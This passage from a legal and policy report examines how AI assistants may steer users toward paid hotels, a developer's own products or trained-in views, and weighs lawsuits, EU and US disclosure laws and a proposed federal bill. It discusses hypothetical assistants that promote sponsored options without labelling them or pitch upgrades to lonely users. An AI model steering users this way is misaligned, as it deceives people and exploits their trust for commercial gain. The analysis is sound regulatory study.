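The Munich court was much less receptive to a free speech defence. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes the court's view that an AI's opinion is "the result of an algorithm" and does not express anyone's conviction. An American court is unlikely to agree if the developer deliberately trained the view into its model, as in case 3. The defence is much weaker for the paid hotel recommendation, which is commercial speech and probably misleading.

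### Lawsuits and bills

Most American suits against AI companies over what chatbots tell people concern death, injury or reputation, where the loss is large enough to pay for a lawyer. They affect advocacy indirectly, because they will help decide whether chatbot output is a product, speech or both. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers. Bhardwaj's opinion article *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (June 2026) urges American courts to do the same to the companies that make the chatbots.

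Several bills would go further. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines and payments to victims when a chatbot participates in a crime, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, but that would not cover ordinary sales talk. The more relevant AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and define harm to include financial injury and some serious distortions of behaviour. A buyer could then bring a product liability claim for lost money, which most American courts and the new EU Directive would not allow. The AI Advertising Disclosure Act would let consumers sue over hidden advertising.

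### One claim over the Lisbon hotel

Suppose a New Yorker asks the travel assistant in case 1 for a hotel and books one of the chain's for three nights. It costs $30 a night more than an equally good hotel nearby. The traveller later reads about the chain's payments and sues the deployer under New York's consumer statute.

The duty is the simplest part because the statute bans deceptive practices aimed at consumers, so the traveller needs no special relationship with the deployer. The unlabelled recommendation is probably deceptive for the same reasons as under Section 5.

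Proving that the assistant steered the traveller depends on records the deployer holds. The traveller's lawyer would ask for the contract with the hotel chain, the system prompt used that day and the log of the conversation. An expert could then run the same question 200 times with the paid instruction and 200 times without it. If the hotel came first 190 times with the instruction and 20 times without, the payment almost certainly explains its position. The test needs the same model version and hotel data, which the deployer may no longer have. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal assumed that evidence the airline failed to produce would not have supported the airline's case, and an American court can sometimes draw a similar inference.

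The traveller must still show that the hotel's position led to the booking. In the book experiments, people chose sponsored books only slightly more often with the neutral chat, which just listed those books first, than with the search page. Even if that small difference was real, only about one in six of those who chose a sponsored book with the neutral chat did so because of the chat, compared with 63% under open persuasion. A claim based on position alone would therefore fail on these statistics.

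Evidence of how the particular traveller behaved can change this. A traveller who asked for the cheapest hotel near the centre, never opened another site and booked within two minutes would have a much stronger case than one who compared ten hotels first. The tribunal in *Moffatt* accepted that the customer would not have flown at full price, because this was consistent with their having investigated the discount and persistently asked for the refund.

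If everything succeeds, the loss is:

3 nights × $30 = $90.

The statute lets a court award legal fees and, if the deployer acted wilfully or knowingly, triple the damages to $270. One hour of an expert's time could cost more than that. Small claims court is cheap but not designed for inquiries into system prompts and model versions. The customer in *Moffatt* needed no such inquiry to recover $650.88 in damages, having a screenshot of the false statement, but a screenshot of the hotel recommendation would not reveal the payment.

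A class action spreads the cost of suing across many guests. If 50,000 guests each paid $90 too much, the total overpayment is $4.5 million. Applying the shares from the book experiments, about $2.8 million of that would be due to steering if the assistant used open persuasion, or about $0.7 million if it used position alone. The statistics can therefore help estimate the total loss from steering, even though they cannot identify which guests the assistant steered. The instruction and the payment are also the same for everyone, though the deployer would say that each conversation was different and each guest had their own reasons for booking.

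The class may never reach a court, because many companies' terms require arbitration and forbid class actions, and the Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). In the EU, approved consumer organisations can seek orders and compensation on behalf of groups. In the Hamm case, a consumer organisation won an order against the false answers without having to find a patient who had believed them. The New York attorney general could likewise act for all the guests and demand the deployer's records before suing.

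## What an assistant should have to disclose

A traveller who sues over the hotel in Lisbon must get evidence of the hotel chain's payment from the deployer's records, long after the trip. A disclosure rule would require the assistant to reveal the payment before the traveller books. The assistant could also disclose that it is an AI, that its company profits more from some choices than others, or what values its developer trained into it. These facts need different notices because a payment can change from one answer to the next, while a company's interest in selling its own subscription hardly changes.

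| What the user learns | Rules in force | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is an AI | Article 50 of the AI Act; several US state laws | More state and federal bills |
| Someone paid for this answer | General advertising law; Utah's law on mental health chatbots | AI Advertising Disclosure Act |
| The company has a stake of its own | General consumer law, unless the stake is obvious; Utah's law | Digital Fairness Act, for agents that conclude contracts |
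| Training gave the model certain aims | US procurement rules, for federal agencies only | The FTC's policy statement of July 2026 |

Lawmakers have focused most on making assistants identify themselves as AI, which users usually know already, and least on making them disclose aims that come from training.

### Identifying the assistant as an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026, a date the European Parliament and Council kept when they postponed other parts of the Act in July. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. *AI Act update*, from the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, notes that generative systems already on the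 market had until 2 December to comply. If a hotel pays for an assistant to recommend it, the mark shows that AI generated the recommendation but not that the hotel paid for it.

Providers can skip the Article 50(1) notice if the user is obviously dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, confine this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions is not, nor is calling the product an "assistant". The Commission also expects reminders where users could easily be misled or become attached, such as with financial advice or AI companions.

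The companion in case 5 would therefore have to remind its lonely user from time to time that it is software. The reminder may protect someone who has begun to forget that, but this user's problem is the sales pitch. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a label like this did not change how persuasive the chatbot was.

The Commission asks more of AI agents, which can make bookings and purchases. They should disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act, and identify themselves again to their own user at key steps such as authorisation. The obvious purpose is to let a hotel clerk know which customer the agent represents. But if the hotel pays the agent's deployer a commission, telling the traveller "I am acting for you" is only half true. An authority could argue that the agent must disclose the commission too. A court might disagree, since Article 50(1) only requires that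 people know they are dealing with an AI. Either way, the Commission accepts that consumer law applies separately, so complying with Article 50 does not excuse an unlabelled advertisement.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. Five states (California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine) passed laws specifically on chatbots in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) notes that state disclosure laws differ in which commercial settings they cover and in when and how a company must give notice.

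California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies give the notice anyway. Companies must also give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. Utah's general rule is weaker. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) says that a business must disclose its use of AI only if the consumer clearly asks, but that people in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions.

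From 1 January 2027, Washington will require companion chatbots to give clear and ongoing notice that they are automated, as Mondaq's *Washington State Enacts First of Its Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law* reports. On the same day, New York will ban a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Labeling Act* (2026), would make every chatbot identify itself as an AI. All of these rules would allow the travel assistant to identify itself as software without disclosing the hotel's payment.

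### Utah's rule for mental health chatbots

The chapter of the Utah Code on *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires mental health chatbots to label advertisements and disclose any sponsorship or "business affiliation". A chatbot that recommended a sister company's sleep app would therefore have to disclose the connection, even if that company paid nothing for the recommendation.

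The ban on using people's messages for advertising also covers how the chatbot presents an ad. The exception for advertising the chatbot itself covers only the decision whether to show the ad. If the companion in case 5 were a mental health chatbot, it could bring up the premium plan because the user had mentioned feeling low, but it could not build the pitch around the user's loneliness. That restriction would probably protect this user more than a label would.

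The law covers a chatbot only if its conversations resemble confidential talks with a licensed therapist and either the company claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. A chatbot sold only for companionship may therefore fall outside the law. The state's consumer protection division can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can make the company give up money it earned unlawfully. The law does not give users a right to sue.

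Other lawmakers have concentrated on children. In spring 2026, the California bill SB 1119 included a requirement to prevent chatbots from advertising products in conversation with a child. S. 4199, a bill in the U.S. Congress, lists deceptive advertising among the risks chatbots pose to minors.

### The AI Advertising Disclosure Act

The proposal closest to case 1 is a federal bill that Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced in late August 2026. PolicySoup's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 10146 and says it was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It does not appear to have advanced since. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

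*Magaziner Introduces Bill* (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, 2026) explains that assistants often give a single answer, whereas search engines generally set advertisements apart from other results. It cites a study in which almost all models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. If this is the study by Wu and colleagues, "almost all" overstates the result, since 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The National Consumers League and the National Association of Consumer Advocates support the bill.

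Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a company would have to give notice when an answer:

- mentions or recommends a product, service or company under a commercial arrangement, whether or not the user asked for a recommendation
- gives general advice that such an arrangement has influenced, including by mentioning, ranking or omitting a brand
- relies on a system prompt, retrieval source or fine-tuning data that a third party supplied or funded under such an arrangement
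- contains an affiliate link or referral code.

A "commercial arrangement" is an exchange of money, data, preferential access or anything else of value that influences the content of an AI answer. For example, an airline might give a travel site early access to its fares in return for recommendations.

The bill deals with omissions awkwardly. It mentions them only for advice "not framed as product queries", such as tips for a weekend in Lisbon. Suppose a hotel chain pays to keep a rival out of the answer when a traveller asks directly for a hotel. The answer needs a notice if the chain also wrote or funded the instruction in the system prompt, but it is less clear whether one is needed when the deployer wrote the instruction.

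The part about fine-tuning data is the most ambitious, because it would require disclosure of paid influence that does not appear in the prompt. It is also far too broad as written. Developers buy training examples from data contractors and pay publishers for their archives. Both payments influence answers, so almost everything a modern assistant writes would need a notice. Congress could solve this by covering only arrangements that promote the third party's products or views.

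A deployer, such as a travel site that builds on another company's model, may not know that a hotel chain funded part of the model's training. The bill makes no express exception for ignorance, though a court could award higher damages for knowing violations. Deployers would presumably start asking developers for written assurances.

The notice would have to be in plain language, visible without scrolling, and shown with or before the relevant content. It would have to stay attached when the user saves, exports or shares the conversation. A voice assistant could not lower its volume or pitch while reading the notice. The notice would also have to identify the type of relationship, such as a paid promotion or an affiliate partnership, but the bill does not expressly require the sponsor's name. A traveller who saw "sponsored" above five hotels would not know which one had paid, and would learn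 even less about a hotel missing from the list. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to name the party behind an advertisement, and Congress could copy that requirement.

### Denials, records and damages

The bill would forbid companies from having an assistant deny that it is an AI or has a commercial relationship when a user asks directly. They also could not present sponsored content "as the product of organic AI reasoning". That phrase is open to dispute, because a model instructed to favour a hotel may well reason its way to recommending it. A ban on presenting paid content as independent would be easier to apply.

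Each company would keep an internal register of third-party arrangements that influence its assistant's answers and update it in real time. Users could ask whether any answer in their conversation was subject to one. The model cannot reliably answer this itself because it may have no information about a contract or about who paid for its training data, so the deployer would have to link each answer to the register. These records would also help a regulator or claimant, who currently has to reconstruct a payment's effect from old prompts and model versions.

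These duties would apply to companies that operate a consumer chatbot or AI search feature with more than 50,000 monthly active users. The threshold spares small businesses the cost of keeping a register, but it would also exempt a start-up whose companion chatbot has 40,000 devoted users. The bill would place no duties on advertisers or on developers that only supply the model.

The FTC would enforce the law and write detailed rules within 180 days of enactment. The law would take effect a year after enactment. The FTC could seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, which it generally cannot do for a first breach of Section 5. State attorneys general could also sue, but not a company that the federal government was already suing over the same violation. Stricter state laws would remain in force.

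Injured users could sue for their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A court could triple the award if the company acted wilfully or knowingly, and a successful claimant would recover reasonable legal fees. This would transform the claim over the Lisbon hotel. The guest who overpaid by $90 could receive up to $1,000, or $3,000 if the deployer knew what it was doing. For 50,000 such guests with one violation each, the maximum before tripling is:

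50,000 × $1,000 = $50 million.

The guests' combined overpayment was $4.5 million. Having to pay eleven times that sum would deter deployers and give lawyers a reason to take these cases. But a guest who got a good room at a fair price may not count as "injured", and federal courts require a concrete harm even when a statute sets the damages. The bill also doesn't restrict arbitration clauses, so many claims might never become class actions.

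### The five cases under the bill

The bill's drafters had Case 1, the paid hotel, in mind. The hotel appears in the answer because of the payment, so the deployer must label the recommendation and admit the arrangement if the traveller asks.

The register covers only third-party arrangements, so it mostly excludes case 2, in which a developer recommends its own subscription. If a bank's assistant recommended that subscription and the developer gave the bank a discount in return, the bank would have to disclose the deal. For the same reason, the register excludes the companion in case 5, which sells its own deployer's premium plan.

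Case 3 shows the limit of any rule based on payment. If a developer acts out of conviction when it trains its model to argue against beef, it has no commercial arrangement to disclose, so the cook would get no notice. If a lentil producers' association had funded the training examples, the developer would have to disclose the funding, even in an answer that named no product. The cook's experience would otherwise be identical.

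The bill also does not cover the running shoe in case 4, because no exchange produced the preference. It would cover the shoe if the manufacturer learned of the preference and paid the developer not to change the model.

### Publishing what a model is meant to value

Some developers already disclose the values they try to train into their models. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version forbade the model from steering users to pursue its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or omission. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

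Relying on broad values may well produce better assistants, but it gives an outsider less to check. Under such values, gently pushing a user with heart disease towards lentils could count as care. OpenAI instead treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, which is hard to reconcile with an unrequested argument against beef. A published commitment of this kind also gives the FTC an express promise to enforce. The main weakness of a specification is that it describes the model the developer wanted, so it would not include an unintended preference for one running shoe.

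A published system prompt is more concrete, because anyone can search it for a hotel chain's name. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI promised to publish Grok's after the episode in May 2025. But readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and it doesn't show how the model was trained. A travel site that builds on Claude also writes its own prompt, which Anthropic does not publish.

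The US government requires more disclosure when it is the customer. Under President Trump's July 2025 order on AI purchases, developers that sell language models to federal agencies may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain at least a usage policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report bad outputs.

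The developer in case 3 could therefore probably sell its assistant to a federal agency if it disclosed its view on meat, assuming the view counts as ideological. The arrangement is attractive because a developer can comply by providing an explanation, whereas no developer could supply a perfectly neutral model. But the documents go to the agency, and a home cook sees them only if the developer publishes them. A preference for one brand of shoe is hardly ideological, so the developer would not have to disclose it under these rules.

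An outside auditor could check whether a developer's documents match its product. Levy reports that a California law signed in September 2026 already takes this approach to child safety. It requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. An audit for steering could confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, search the training data for paid material, and test the assistant's answers. Its value would depend on how much access the auditor had and whether the developer could choose a lenient one.

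### Preferences that nobody has found

A developer can disclose which preferences it looked for in its assistant and how small a preference its tests could detect, even though it cannot disclose a preference it does not know about.

Suppose five brands of running shoe are equally good, so a neutral model would put each of them first 20% of the time. If the developer asks 400 test questions, the standard error is:

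√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points.

A model that put one brand first 30% of the time would be easy to detect, since that is five standard errors above the expected 20%. A rate of 22% would usually pass, and the developer would need about 3,200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Among a million buyers, the extra two points would mean 20,000 more recommendations for that brand.

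Testing a model on 1,000 kinds of product at the 5% significance level would produce about 50 false alarms even if the model were perfectly neutral. The developer would have to repeat the tests that raised alarms before announcing anything, and a regulator should not treat every unusual result as a real bias.

A duty to disclose only known preferences would discourage developers from testing for them, as the FTC's theory might. A better rule would require large developers to test the riskiest categories and publish the method and results. Rivals and researchers can check a specific finding, such as "We found no preference larger than three percentage points among these lenders," but not a general claim like "Our assistant is unbiased."

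### Whether notices do any good

Labels had no clear effect on what people chose in the book experiments, and disclosure can make human advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help others estimate the value of jars of coins, and paid some advisers more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive inflated their advice more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount it enough.

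Users also stop reading notices they see all the time. The Commission warns of "banner blindness" and wants disclosures to fit the context. If someone asks an assistant 15 questions a day and a fifth of the answers contain an affiliate link, the Magaziner bill would produce three notices a day, or nearly 1,100 a year. A user who has learned to ignore them will also ignore the one about a high-cost loan.

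There are good reasons to require labels for payments even if the labels don't change the average buyer's choice. They let people who object to sponsorship go elsewhere, and they show journalists and competitors where money is influencing answers. They also make the law easier to enforce, because an authority can prove that a label was missing without proving what consumers would have done. Better wording may help too, since the card quoting the chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's influence in the policy experiment. But a label is not a sufficient safeguard when the rest of the answer is a skilful sales pitch.

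### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say as well as what it can forbid them to say. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require this disclosure. It reasoned that advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their terms, so the requirement only had to be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

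The Court limited compelled disclosure in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services and abortion is controversial. California also required unlicensed clinics to disclose that they had no licence, in large type and in as many as 13 languages. The Court found this requirement probably unconstitutional too, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice could drown out a clinic's own message.

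A label reading "This hotel paid to appear here" should easily survive a legal challenge because it is factual, concerns the deployer's own service and corrects a likely misunderstanding. The Magaziner bill's broad wording on training data is more vulnerable because it could require a commercial notice on nearly every answer, which would burden the company and tell consumers little. Advertisers are already making this sort of argument. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) quotes the industry's complaint that the California law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech".

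Compelling disclosure of trained-in values would be much harder, because a lasagne recipe is not an advertisement and whether people should eat meat is controversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force large social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. That court would see a similar problem with a duty to publish a model's position on contested subjects. A duty to publish the results of brand tests would be legally safer, particularly for a developer that advertises its shopping advice. Putting disclosure conditions in government contracts avoids part of the difficulty, since a developer that dislikes them can decline the contract.

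### Keeping payment out of the answer

The advertising industry would instead prefer to keep advertisements separate from answers, as OpenAI says it does. People recognise a boxed advertisement and can skip it without judging every sentence of the reply. The company still earns its income, and users who cannot afford a subscription still have a free assistant. But Snyder warns that affiliate and shopping arrangements are harder to see than ordinary advertisements, and proposes asking whether users understand that content is sponsored. By that standard, a box around the hotel advertisement is not enough if the deployer also earns more when travellers book certain hotels from the answer.

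A ban on paid influence over answers would go further than disclosure. Its supporters can argue that an assistant has a great deal of information about its user, adapts its arguments to that person and sells effectively even when its promotions are labeled. If the deployer cannot accept payment for influencing answers, it has no reason to build sales pitches into them. EU financial law already applies this reasoning to advisers who call themselves independent, and a duty of loyalty could have the same effect for assistants.

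Opponents of a ban can reply that commissions fund many free comparison services, and that some users would gladly accept clearly labelled sponsored answers in return for a better free assistant. A ban might also favour the largest companies, which can promote their own products without taking anyone's money. In the United States, a ban on truthful, labelled advertising would need a stronger justification than a labelling rule, because the government must show that a less restrictive rule would not work. Evidence that labels fail would therefore help the case for a ban. One experiment with free books is a reason to start with loans, medical products and companions, where a successful sales pitch can do the most harm, but it is not enough evidence to ban all sponsored answers.

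Neither separation nor a ban on payments would affect the taught view or the running shoe. Testing for steering could reveal both without relying on users to read anything. A regulator could set the test without finding a contract or proving intent. The test would still need a benchmark, and no independent rating can establish how often a fair assistant should suggest lentils. Even in that case, the developer could publish how often its assistant brings up meat unprompted and let users decide whether they mind.
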